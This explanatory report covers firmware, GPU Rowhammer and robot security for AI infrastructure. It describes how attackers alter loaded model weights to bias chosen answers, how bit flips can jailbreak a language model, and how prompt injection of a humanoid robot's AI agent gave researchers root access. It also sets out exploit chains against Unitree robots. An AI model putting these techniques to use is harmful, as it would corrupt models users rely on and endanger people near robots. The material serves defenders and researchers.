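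The reply is consistent with Eclypsium's account, since the attack needs the protective settings to be off and Eclypsium said that the controls work only as well as their configuration allows. The disagreement is about how many servers run without these protections, and there is little evidence on that. Schneier (2026) says in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that the IOMMU is off in default BIOS settings, but this does not show how many servers in AI data centres leave it off. Cloud providers that give virtual machines direct access to a GPU generally need the IOMMU to keep customers apart, so it is more likely to be off on a server used by only one organisation.

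Eclypsium's two conditions may also amount to one. NVIDIA confirmed in its own tests that someone who controls a BMC can turn off Secure Boot by changing the server's stored start-up settings. On many servers these settings also control the IOMMU, so the same attacker might be able to turn it off at the next restart.

Attackers can get the starting access through flaws in DPUs as well as BMCs. In *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Lyakhov, who works for Eclypsium, describes how he bypassed Secure Boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3, installed malicious code that starts before the card's operating system, and attacked the server's memory from there. In July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed another BlueField flaw, CVE-2026-65094, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Cyber Security News reported that the flaw could let an attacker write to unintended places in memory and run code, and that the attack scenario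 involves a user of a virtual machine. So a cloud customer might be able to reach the DPU from a rented machine. A malicious company that writes DPU firmware would already have the starting access and would not need a flaw.

The demonstration assumes an attacker who can already write anywhere in a server's memory. Such an attacker could probably also copy the weights, read users' conversations or take over the operating system. Geller describes the host machine as the easiest target, and an attacker who fully controls its operating system can change the model without touching any firmware. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence about how likely such an attack is. It is much better evidence about what happens after a break-in, because Eclypsium altered a loaded model, pushed particular answers in a chosen direction and left the model working well enough to keep answering.

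Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and called them credible and worth taking seriously, according to Kalaycı. Their opinion supports the technique but does not show how often real servers meet the conditions. Eclypsium also briefed the US National Security Agency and CISA.

Both companies have a commercial interest in how the attack is presented. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises its firmware checks for GPUs. Ten months before the demonstration, the company announced that it had joined NVIDIA Inception, a programme for startups (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA sells the DPUs, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as one that correct settings solve. But NVIDIA helped to demonstrate an attack on its own platform, which is some reason to believe the attack works.

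### Rowhammer: changing GPU memory by reading it

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Repeatedly reading one row can drain charge from neighboring rows until a bit flips from 1 to 0 or the reverse. By repeatedly reading its own data, a program can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to change nearby data that it has no permission to write. Rowhammer results from the physics of the chip, so it can occur even when all the machine's firmware is genuine and up to date.

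Memory chips defend against this by restoring the charge in every row many times a second. Many also detect rows that a program is reading unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows an extra time. Attackers get around this detection by reading decoy rows as well, so that the chip misses the rows used in the attack.

Researchers had studied the effect in ordinary computer memory for a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed it on a separate graphics card in *GPUHammer*. They produced eight bit flips across four banks (sections of the memory chips) on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out. They assumed that the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU, as some cloud services allow, and that error correction is off.

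A single flip was enough to ruin a model. The models in the experiment stored each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign *s*, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *m*. For ordinary values, the weight is

w = (−1)<sup>s</sup> × 2<sup>e − 15</sup> × (1 + m/1024)

The highest bit of the exponent is worth 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 normally makes the weight 65,536 (2<sup>16</sup>) times larger. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the calculations that use it. Across five image recognition models, accuracy fell by between 56 and 80 percentage points. Osborne reports that in the worst case it fell from 80% to 0.1%, which is what random guessing would achieve with 1,000 categories of picture.

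In 2026 three further attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, went beyond damaging data and took over machines. All three flip bits in the GPU's page tables, which record the memory each program may use. Corrupting the right entry lets the attacker's program reach memory that belongs to others, including the server's main memory. GDDRHammer and GeForge took over the whole machine only with the IOMMU off, but GPUBreach also worked with it on. The IOMMU would stop a hostile DPU, but it therefore does not fully protect against Rowhammer.

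### What error correction does

The A6000 and similar cards can store extra bits to detect and repair errors. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) worked out in *GPUThor* that these cards keep one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. If one bit in the 16 bytes flips, the card repairs it. If two flip, the card detects the error but can't repair it, and all work on the GPU stops until someone resets it. If three flip, the card may treat the damage as a single error, flip the wrong bit and keep running.

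NVIDIA recommends error correction as the main defence against Rowhammer, and it was enough against the first four attacks, which caused so few bit flips that two rarely fell close together. Error correction uses 6.25% of the card's memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers turn it off.

GPUThor causes far more bit flips, mainly because it spends more of its time on the rows that cause them and less on decoys. The table gives the rates Lin and colleagues compare, all with error correction off.

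| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

At these rates, some bit flips fall close together. On four banks of each card, the team found 387 places where two bits had flipped within the same 16 bytes and two places where three bits had.

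The team could test error correction only on the A6000, because the company that rented them the other cards did not let them turn it on. GPUThor caused 94 errors that the A6000 could not correct, about one an hour, and each stopped the GPU. With a typical cloud recovery time of about 20 minutes, the GPU would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

The same errors can give an attacker control of the server. After a double error, programs on the GPU keep running for about ten milliseconds, long enough for the attack to finish if the IOMMU is off. Lin and colleagues say the IOMMU is commonly off on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. They also found one triple error, which the card wrongly repaired without stopping. They used that error to take control of the server even with the IOMMU on.

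Error correction still makes the attack much slower and may give an operator time to notice, so their conclusion that attackers can "easily" bypass it seems too strong. The whole attack takes about a minute with error correction off. With it on, the preparation took four days, the attacker had the card to themselves, and only one triple error turned up in four banks.

### Affected cards and available fixes

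GPUThor works on NVIDIA's A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, which are Ampere-generation GPUs with GDDR6 memory. GeForge also caused bit flips on the RTX 3060, a consumer card. Lin and colleagues got no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tried, or on cards with GDDR6X or high-bandwidth memory (HBM). GPUHammer had also failed to flip bits on an A100, an older data centre GPU with HBM.

The GPUs in NVIDIA's large AI servers, including the B300, use HBM, so current evidence suggests that Rowhammer mainly threatens workstations, university clusters and cheaper cloud services rather than the machines that run the largest models. That could change as attacks improve. In 2025 the A6000 seemed to have only 16 weak bits per gigabyte, but little more than a year later a better attack found about 7,000 times as many. Lin and colleagues think that HBM's built-in error correction would remain vulnerable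 to multiple bit flips, but they have not shown this on a GPU.

The Toronto team told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026. NVIDIA asked them to keep it confidential until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. Owners of existing cards cannot expect a complete repair, because the weakness is in the memory chips. Osborne says no software patch can fix it. Lin and colleagues are slightly more hopeful, and suggest that changes to GPU drivers might add some defences already used in ordinary computers, such as keeping different users' data further apart. The stronger measures they describe, including better error correction and memory that counts how often each row is read, mostly need new hardware.

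For now, an operator can turn on error correction and the IOMMU, and avoid sharing a card between customers who do not trust each other. A sudden rise in corrected errors is a warning sign. But the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a triple error that the card wrongly repairs looks like an ordinary correction.

### Crude damage and targeted bias

Cutting a model's accuracy to 0.1% is sabotage, much like cutting the power. The model becomes useless, and its operator will probably notice within hours and reload it. The two answers in Eclypsium's demonstration are more worrying because they look normal. Nobody knows the true probability that China will invade Taiwan, so an analyst has nothing to compare the model's figure with. A patient with chest pain asks the chatbot because they do not know what to do, so they may not recognize a bad answer.

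Targeted bias takes more work. The attacker has to find out which weights influence the answer and how much to change them, probably by experimenting on a copy of the model. Someone with full access to memory could steal a copy, and many models are free to download. The attacker then has to write exact values to exact memory locations. A compromised DPU can do this, but a Rowhammer attack can flip only the bits that happen to be weak on a particular card.

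Rowhammer is becoming less crude, however. GPUHammer could flip about one bit in 500 million (16 per gigabyte), while GPUThor's rate on the A5000 is closer to one in 23,000. A targeted change may also need very few flips. According to the title of *PrisonBreak*, a paper cited by Lin and colleagues, at most 25 well-chosen flips can jailbreak a large language model, making it answer requests it was trained to refuse. An attacker who corrupts the page tables no longer depends on weak bits, because the corrupted entries let a program write any data to GPU memory. The attacker can then change weights as precisely as someone who controls the DPU.

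Operators can test a running model by regularly asking it a fixed set of questions and comparing its answers with those of a clean copy. Almost any question would reveal a collapse in accuracy, but a bias on one subject chosen by the attacker would show up only if the test covered that subject.

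## How firmware and cloud services expose robots

An attacker who controls a robot's main computer can change both how the robot moves and what its AI model answers. Most of the public evidence on how to gain that control concerns Unitree, which makes the G1 humanoid. Its robots aren't necessarily less secure than others. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable.

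The table lists four exposures that researchers made public in 2025 and 2026. In security notices about robots, "firmware" means everything the maker installs on the main computer, including the operating system and the software that controls walking.

| Exposure | Robots | Where the fault was | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote tunnel, 2025 | Go1 robot dog | Another company's cloud service, which Unitree pre-installed | Unitree shut the service down |
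| Bluetooth set-up flaw, September 2025 | Go2 and B2 robot dogs, G1 and H1 humanoids | Firmware shared by all four | Unitree announced fixes that month |
| Forgeable updates, February 2026 | Apparently all models then on sale | Unitree's update format | No known fix |
| Bluetooth and cloud chain, August 2026 | G1 EDU, the version for researchers | Unitree's firmware and cloud service | Cloud fixed in July 2026; firmware fix reported in September |

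### The tunnel in the Go1

Home and office networks normally block connections that start from the internet. A tunnel gets around this by having a device inside the network connect to an outside server. People elsewhere can then reach the device through that server. Manufacturers often use tunnels for remote support.

Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a backdoor service in their own Go1 robot dogs. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, anyone who found the service's web interface could, without logging in, see where Go1s were and watch live video from those that were online. To control a robot fully, an intruder also needed the password of the Raspberry Pi, the small computer inside it, and many owners leave such passwords at the factory setting. Makris and Finisterre confirmed the flaw on each other's robots. They also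 found that Go1s at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some point.

The tunnel service belonged to a third party, and the researchers objected that Unitree had installed it without telling users. This made it an especially intrusive opaque dependency, because owners had no reason to suspect that a company they had never heard of could connect strangers to a camera in their laboratory.

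Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the service's management key and used it to change data and programs on users' machines. Taken literally, this means one key gave access to many customers' robots and someone used it, although Unitree may have been referring to the researchers' tests. The company shut the service down and said that newer models, including the Go2 and its humanoids, were unaffected. The public catalogue entry, CVE-2025-2894, also includes advice for owners to disable the robot's end of the tunnel.

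### One Bluetooth flaw in four models

To connect a new robot to Wi-Fi, the owner's phone sends it the network's name and password over Bluetooth. Unitree's robots treated anyone who encrypted a certain fixed word with the right keys as an authorised user, but they all used the same keys, which Makris had published in July 2025. The robots then put the name and password they received into a system command without checking them. An attacker could therefore hide commands in the password, and the robot would run them as root, the Linux account with full control of the computer.

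Makris and Finisterre disclosed the flaw on 20 September 2025 and called it UniPwn. IEEE Spectrum reported that UniPwn was, to its knowledge, the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) that Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids had the same flaw because all Unitree models use firmware derived from MIT Cheetah, the software of a four-legged research robot. The firmware has two main branches, the G1's and the Go2's. The flaw affects versions up to 1.4.4 in the first branch (G1 and H1) and up to 1.1.8 in the second (Go2 and B2). AMI's flaw spread between server brands in a similar way, but here a single company carried the code from product to product. The flaw is in a script that restarts the robot's Wi-Fi, which Unitree, rather than MIT, probably added when it turned the research code into a product.

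The researchers had first written to Unitree in May, and Unitree stopped answering in July. On 29 September the company announced on LinkedIn that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. By 2026 it had at least reworked the keys, so an attacker needed a separate one for each G1.

Researchers have kept finding flaws. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) describes one in Go2 versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4 that also lets an attacker run commands on the robot. OffSeq lists its severity as 9.4 out of 10 and knew of no attacks using it when the entry appeared on 24 October.

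### Updates that anyone can forge

Unitree encrypts its update files, which hides their contents but does not prove who made them. The encryption is symmetric, so the same key encrypts and decrypts the files. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a hackers' group's notice about another of Makris's findings, explains that a robot derives the key from a number in the update file and constants in its own update program. Anyone with a copy of that program can also derive the key, then unpack a genuine update, change it and repack it.

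The file also contains a hash, but anyone who alters the file can compute a new one, so the robot cannot verify that the firmware came from Unitree. AHA! recommends signatures, though Supermicro's servers had them and did not check them properly.

A forged update can replace the robot's whole operating system. AHA! says such an update could destroy the robot or install a back door that survives later updates. The attacker still has to get the file onto the robot, and NVD's *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* (2026) notes that there was no publicly documented way to do this without the owner's knowledge. The danger is more immediate for people who buy a robot second-hand or send it away for repair, because someone else has had physical access to it.

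AHA! did not warn Unitree before publishing, citing the company's past hostility to such reports. A fix would be awkward in any case, because robots already sold are designed to receive unsigned files. The first update that made them require signatures would itself have to be unsigned.

One benefit of the weak encryption is that outsiders can read the firmware. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Olivier Laflamme needed only a few things for his work on the G1, including a firmware encryption scheme that researchers had already broken.

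### Bluetooth, cloud, app and firmware in the G1

Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 and found two ways to get root access to the computer that controls its walking. He published both on 27 August 2026.

The first, CVE-2026-76639, starts in the robot's chatbot service, which lets users upload files for the chatbot to draw on. The service did not check file names, so an attacker on the same network as the robot could place a file in a folder whose contents another service runs as root, and could thus gain control of the robot's legs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) adds that a bridge into the robot's internal messaging system required no authentication.

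The second, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth and depends on several components:

1. The robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of its secret key, without Bluetooth pairing. This was meant to be safe because only Unitree's cloud could decrypt the copy.
2. Unitree's phone app normally sends the encrypted copy to the cloud and gets the key back. By taking the app apart, Laflamme learned how to make the same request.
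3. The cloud checked that the request came from a valid Unitree account, but not that the account owned the robot. Anyone with a free account could therefore get the key of any G1 nearby.
4. The key unlocked the Wi-Fi set-up functions. There the firmware copied incoming data into a 500-byte space without checking its length, which let Laflamme overwrite neighbouring memory and run commands as root.

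Operating systems place programs at random positions in memory to make this last step harder. Laflamme got around this by using the chatbot flaw to find where the Bluetooth program was.

Someone who inspected only the firmware could reasonably have considered the key exchange sound, because the ownership check was missing from Unitree's server. No review of the cloud service would have found the overflow, which was in the firmware.

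Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme's report, and the change protected every robot at once. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that an attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. An update for the firmware faults took longer. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), from the small British trade site Modern Robotics & A.I., says that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. It adds that the update reportedly blocks the attack chain, but that Laflamme has not tested it.

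Unitree behaved much better than it had in 2025. It paid Laflamme a reward of at least $5,000, and he called the collaboration close to ideal.

His Bluetooth attack works only within radio range, but a flaw in a cloud service may be exploitable from anywhere. Qu, Xu and Xiao presented *Skynet Starter Kit* at the 2025 Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany. They described a flaw in Unitree's cloud management that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. They also got root access through the robot's AI agent by using prompt injection, which means giving it instructions that it should have refused.

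### What the G1 sends to its maker

The G1 also sends data to Unitree even when no one has hacked it. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, recorded this traffic for ten minutes on 9 September 2025. The robot encrypts what it sends, so he intercepted the data inside the robot as programs passed it on to be encrypted.

Mayoral-Vilches found status reports of about 4.5 kilobytes, which the robot was set to send every 300 seconds. They contained battery voltages and temperatures, the robot's orientation, joint positions and temperatures, a list of running services, and processor and memory use. Within five seconds of starting, the robot connected to one server for these reports and another for updates. He places both in China's network infrastructure, although the robot's settings list one address for China and a "global" one for everywhere else.

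The study's abstract also says that the robot sends audio, visual and spatial data, but the evidence does not show this. The G1 has microphones, a depth camera and a laser scanner, and their data circulates on the robot's internal network. In *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter account of the same work, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) acknowledge that their limited inspection could not confirm that any of this data went to the servers.

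The study's own figures make continuous video unlikely. It gives a transmission rate of 1.03 megabits per second to the main server, which would be enough for video. It also says that the robot sent that server 187,378 bytes in ten minutes, and the average rate was therefore

187,378 × 8 bits ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 2,500 bits per second

This is about 400 times lower than the stated rate, and less than an ordinary mobile phone call uses. The higher figure may describe the speed of short bursts. The robot was almost certainly not streaming video to that server during those ten minutes, but it could still have sent a few photographs or used another route. The chatbot service had its own connection to a third server, and the robot also contains Amazon software for streaming video. The two or three status reports expected in ten minutes would account for only a small part of the total, so most of the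 traffic remains unexplained.

Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy notice, request for consent or way to opt out. The robot restarts the reporting services if someone stops them and encrypts the settings that contain the server addresses. He recommends that owners block the traffic at their firewall, but they may then lose updates and other cloud functions.

The study's conclusions are harder to use than its measurements. It calls the G1 an espionage platform but gives its security a B+. It also says the robot has no hard-coded secrets, although it recovered an encryption key that is identical on every G1. Alias Robotics develops the AI security software that the study recommends as a defence.

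### Espionage or carelessness

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the US House committee on China, called the Go1 tunnel "an intentional and dangerous breach of our national security". Makris told Axios that he and Finisterre, who discovered the tunnel, could not say whether Unitree had intended to build a surveillance back door or had just been sloppy. He asked the same question about UniPwn and said that both answers were equally bad. Unitree presented itself as the victim of hackers and said that many robots on the market have such tunnel services.

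Most of the technical evidence is consistent with carelessness. Default passwords, a key shared by all units and unchecked input are among the most common mistakes in connected devices. They also let anyone in, including people who might use a robot to attack Unitree. An AI agent that Mayoral-Vilches ran on a G1 found a private key for Unitree's cloud in a file any program on the robot could read, but he did not use it to log in.

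Unitree has little need for such flaws, because it writes the updates and runs the cloud service that could decrypt every G1's key. If it wanted to spy on a customer, or a government ordered it to, it could probably do so through these ordinary channels. The flaws are therefore weak evidence of a plan to spy, and fixing all of them would leave Unitree's own access in place.

On the other side, a deliberate flaw is easier to deny than a malicious update. Someone at Unitree must also have decided to install the Go1 tunnel, so it was not a coding mistake. It could have been meant for an innocent purpose such as remote support, but that doesn't explain why the company kept quiet about it.

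Mayoral-Vilches also argues that the G1's automatic restarts and encrypted settings suggest that Unitree anticipated attempts to turn off its surveillance. But these features are weak evidence of intent, because restarting a failed service is normal in machines that have to keep running, and earlier in the same study he praises the encryption for protecting Unitree's intellectual property and users' data.

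Researchers who have a robot to examine can establish what it sends, who can get in and whether the maker told its customers. To learn why the maker built it that way, they would need internal messages, the history of the code, or the tunnel operator's records of who connected to which robots, none of which has become public. The motive may not matter much to some buyers. Mayoral-Vilches points out that Chinese law can require companies to hand over data they hold in China, whatever their reason for collecting it.

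### Similar faults in American products

The American company Ghost Robotics makes the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. In version 0.27.2, the robot's control protocol had neither encryption nor authentication. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025) explains that an attacker could take full control of the robot by recording and imitating the traffic between it and the operator's tablet. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* reports that the phone app also contained login details for the robot.

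Nine months later, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) reported three more flaws, in version 5.5.0 of the app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, then watch its cameras and steer it. An intruder with a modified app could join an operator's session unnoticed, and an attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. On 27 July, INCIBE knew of no fix and recorded no attacks using these flaws.

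These faults in the Vision 60, which the US Air Force has tried out, are about as basic as Unitree's. They make it harder to argue that missing passwords and exposed keys are in themselves signs of Chinese espionage. However, they are not evidence about cloud services, because all the robot's known flaws require the attacker to be on a nearby network.

Each robot vacuum cleaner from the American brand Shark has a certificate for connecting to the company's cloud. The researcher tokay0 found that he could use one vacuum's certificate to send commands to others in the same cloud region, and he took control of a second vacuum that he had bought. On some models he could also get the live camera picture, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. In 24 hours he saw about 674,000 serial numbers that responded in a way linked to the command feature, although this does not mean that anyone hacked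 them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Shark fixed the fault on its servers in July 2026.

Broader figures come from a database that the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hackers' conference, launched on 2 December 2026. Of 255 flaws specific to robots, attackers could exploit 167 over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group found evidence of a fix for only 127 of the 255, about half, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. The database covers only published flaws, so it over-represents robots that researchers can afford. Some makers may also have fixed flaws without saying so. Still, the figures suggest that Unitree's record is not unusual.

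### When the compromised machine can move

Laflamme said an attacker with root access to a G1 could, among other things, change its perception and movement software, replace its AI models, and turn off collision detection and other safety checks. He put the robot's weight at about 90 pounds (41 kg), enough to injure a child it ran into. He did not demonstrate an injury, and neither UniPwn nor the G1 chain has a known victim. The database's compilers judged that 81 of the 255 robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but they stress that this is their own analysis.

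Attacks could also spread between nearby robots. Makris and Finisterre warned that a robot infected with UniPwn could automatically find others in Bluetooth range and take them over, but their published demonstration only restarted a robot. Laflamme tested the spread of his attack between two G1s in one room. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that real outbreaks would depend on how owners configure, patch and operate their robots.

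UniPwn could spread without the internet because every robot had the same keys. Laflamme's attack needed a new key from Unitree's cloud for each robot, so Unitree could stop the spread with one change on its server. Unitree cannot stop UniPwn this way on robots whose owners never installed the fix. Makris also warned that an intruder could block firmware updates, as an implant in a server's BMC can.

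Safety stops are unreliable when they depend on software that an attacker controls. The Vision 60's administration page included the emergency stop, so an intruder could halt the robot mid-job. The flaw that locks out the operator is worse because it may leave them unable to stop the robot from the tablet. Limits on speed and force have the same weakness if the main computer enforces them. Joint controllers could enforce their own limits if the main computer cannot rewrite their firmware.

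A switch that cuts power to the motors without going through any software would work even on a completely compromised robot. But a humanoid needs power to stand, so it would collapse, possibly onto the person who pressed the switch. Sitting down safely requires working balance software, which runs on the computer the attacker may control.

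## What a bill of materials reveals and misses

A bill of materials is a list of the parts in a product. When researchers announce a flaw in a widely used piece of code, an operator with good lists can search them for that code instead of asking every manufacturer. The search finds only the parts the lists name correctly, and firmware is among the hardest software to list.

### What the lists record

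A software bill of materials (SBOM) covers programs and libraries. In *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations set out what each entry should contain. A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) covers physical parts and the companies and factories they come from. CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023) sets out its standard fields.

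The table shows a simplified entry of each kind. The software is lighttpd, a small open-source web server found in some of AMI's BMC firmware. The chip's details are mostly placeholders from CISA's framework.

| | Web server in BMC firmware (SBOM) | Chip on the main board (HBOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | lighttpd | Controller chip |
| Maker | The lighttpd project | Supplied by ACMEcom, made by Semiconductor Foundry Ltd in Fab 10 |
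| Version | 1.4.50 | Hardware version 3.2 |
| Identifier | pkg:generic/lighttpd@1.4.50 | Manufacturer's part number |
| Belongs to | BMC firmware image | Main board |
| Other details | Licence, hash of the program file | Factory location, assembly and test by XYZ Inc., 10 nm process |

An SBOM should also state who made it, when, with which tool, and whether they worked from the source code or the finished file.

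In an HBOM, an assembly bought from another company gets its own list, which links to the main one. CISA argues that an HBOM stays useful longer than a supplier declaration, which covers only the rules in force when the supplier signed it. If a government later bans another chip maker, the buyer can search the HBOM again. An HBOM is less useful for firmware, because it can name the firmware's provider and the version shipped, but the framework does not cover where the code came from.

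### The G7 guidance for AI systems

An AI-BOM extends the SBOM to models and data. CISA supported the idea as early as 2023, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a set of minimum elements, with 50 fields in seven groups, to supplement those of an ordinary SBOM.

| Group | Fields | What they record |
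|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when, how and with which tool |
| System-level properties | 9 | The system's producer, version, components, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's producer, version, hash, training, limitations and licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Where the data came from, what it contains, how sensitive it is |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system; a link to an HBOM, if one exists |
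| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security contacts, known flaws |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results; measures such as uptime and speed |

Only two of the 50 fields concern the machines the AI runs on. Firmware appears as one example of infrastructure software, alongside package managers and software frameworks. To find out what a BMC image contains, an operator still needs a separate SBOM from the image's supplier. The model's hash covers only the file, not the copy in GPU memory.

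The guidance described in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, is voluntary. The group considered adding a field for how autonomously a system acts, which would help judge the damage a compromised robot could do, but left it out because countries may handle the question differently. According to the guidance, an AI-BOM is not enough by itself and needs to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners. ANSSI expects the guidance to change as AI develops.

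### Lists made by the supplier

A supplier can produce an SBOM while building the firmware. A tool reads the files that specify which packages the build system fetches, and records the packages' names and versions. The supplier is best placed to do this because it has information that the finished firmware file may no longer contain.

However, different tools often produce different lists for the same software. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared SBOM tools across programming languages and found that agreement on which packages were present was as low as 7.84% to 12.77%. Results also differed between versions of the same tool, and the tools identified package licences correctly less than 20% of the time. Six months later, CISA wrote that SBOM data had improved so much since 2021 that recipients could expect it to be accurate. That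 seems too optimistic, because when two tools list different packages for the same software, at least one list is wrong or incomplete.

### Lists made from the finished firmware

An outsider who has only the finished image starts by unpacking it into separate program files. These files have no component list, but they usually contain readable text, such as error messages, copyright notices and version numbers. Each file also names the shared libraries it loads when it runs. Most tools compare these clues with either a catalogue of product names or a database of features from known libraries.

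Results depend heavily on the tool used to generate the bill of materials. *UniBOM* (2025) reports that two general-purpose tools missed most of the components in unpacked firmware from internet-connected devices. Only Syft and the UniBOM tool, which uses Syft internally, could analyse the files successfully.

A reference cannot help identify a component that is not in it, and firmware makers' private code is often missing. In *RelicBOM*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested tools on 1,173 program files from 718 projects in Debian, a version of Linux, using only projects missing from the references. The best of four existing tools identified the right project for three files, while their own tool, RelicBOM, did so for 464 (39.6%).

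RelicBOM uses a language model to suggest components from the text in a file. Fixed rules then discard any suggestion that the file does not support. Without these rules, the tool would have reported more than six components per file instead of about one, and most of the extra ones would have been libraries that the file loads but does not contain. Even with the rules, about a fifth of its entries were wrong.

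An operator usually needs a component's name and version to search for known flaws. RelicBOM got both right for 186 of the 1,066 files whose version was known, or about 17%. No tool that relies on text could have identified some of the rest, because 198 of the 1,173 files contained no mention of their own project.

These figures come from a deliberately hard sample, so they do not show how well the tools work on ordinary firmware, where common components such as OpenSSL are easier to recognise. Yu and colleagues also examined 101 proprietary firmware images from network security appliances and two automotive companies. RelicBOM reported 193 products, including 148 that two widely used tools both missed. In one car entertainment system, a file whose name suggested a graphics library contained text from the QNX operating system, including its version number. Two researchers checked the 148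 products and found evidence for all of them in the files. Without a complete list from the manufacturers, nobody knows how many components RelicBOM itself missed.

### Searching the lists after a new flaw

In July 2024 the CERT Coordination Center's *Use-after-free vulnerability in lighttpd version 1.4.50 and earlier* (2024) warned that attackers could crash the web server or read parts of its memory. An operator with SBOMs for every server could have responded as follows:

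1. Search the lists for lighttpd, version 1.4.50 or earlier. This gives a set of affected firmware images.
2. Look up which servers run those images, using the operator's own inventory.
3. Check whether each manufacturer has said that the flaw affects its product. A component can contain a flaw that attackers cannot reach in a particular product, and manufacturers can publish this in a machine-readable notice called a VEX.
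4. Install a fix or, if there is none, restrict access to the BMC or replace the server.

The same search would have been useless for almost six years before that, because the flaw had no CVE number, the public identifier that most searches rely on. The lighttpd developers fixed the flaw in August 2018 but did not get it a number, and AMI did not pick up the fix. Binarly's *How an Old Bug in Lighttpd Gained New Life in AMI BMC* (2024) describes how the company found the old code in BMC firmware for Intel and Lenovo servers by scanning the finished images. The Intel server went on sale a few years after the developers fixed the flaw. The flaw received a number, CVE-2018-25103, in June 2024.

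A list could still have helped during those years. A careful buyer would have seen a web server from 2018 or earlier in supposedly current firmware, and might have asked what else AMI had not updated.

The third step can also fail. Intel and Lenovo declined to fix the flaw because they no longer supported the servers, yet Intel's entry in the public notice lists its status as "Not Affected". The CERT Coordination Center added a comment that Intel's products were affected and that users should replace them. Software that read only the status would have treated a vulnerable server as safe.

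### Missing, renamed and outdated entries

Operators also want to use the lists to identify machines that a flaw does not affect. CISA says that if a component is not on the list, the recipient should be able to conclude that a flaw in it does not affect them. This requires a complete list, including the components inside other components. The 2021 guidance asked only for top-level components. The new version asks for all of them, but a server brand can list only what its own suppliers disclose. BMC firmware may pass through five companies, and if one provides no list, the others' lists are incomplete. A supplier can also link to separate lists for its components, but these help only if the buyer can open them.

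A bill of materials may also list code under a name that people don't search for. For example, the libisc library is part of the domain name server BIND, so a search for BIND could miss a list that mentions only libisc. Programmers also copy code from other projects into their own, where it has no separate name. CISA recommends listing such code as a modified copy of the original, but this depends on the programmer remembering where it came from.

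Version numbers cause a similar problem, because a manufacturer can add a security fix to an old version of a library without changing the version number. A search then reports a flaw that is no longer there. Scanning the finished image for the flawed code can avoid both problems. Binarly used this method to search its collection of Supermicro firmware for faults in the update check. A search by component name would have missed them because they were in Supermicro's own code.

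An accurate list may also describe firmware other than what is on the machine. NVIDIA has fixed two flaws in the start-up code of the BMC in its DGX B200 server, according to Cybersecurity News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist*. An operator who checks only the fixed release's list will wrongly conclude that servers still running the older firmware are safe. Every release therefore needs its own list, and operators have to keep each list for as long as any machine runs that release. They also need to know which version each machine is running, and because a compromised BMC can report the wrong one, attestation is meant to establish it.

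### Counterfeit chips

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists the parts a manufacturer believes it bought. If a distributor delivers a fake chip with the right part number, the list will look the same as if the chip were real.

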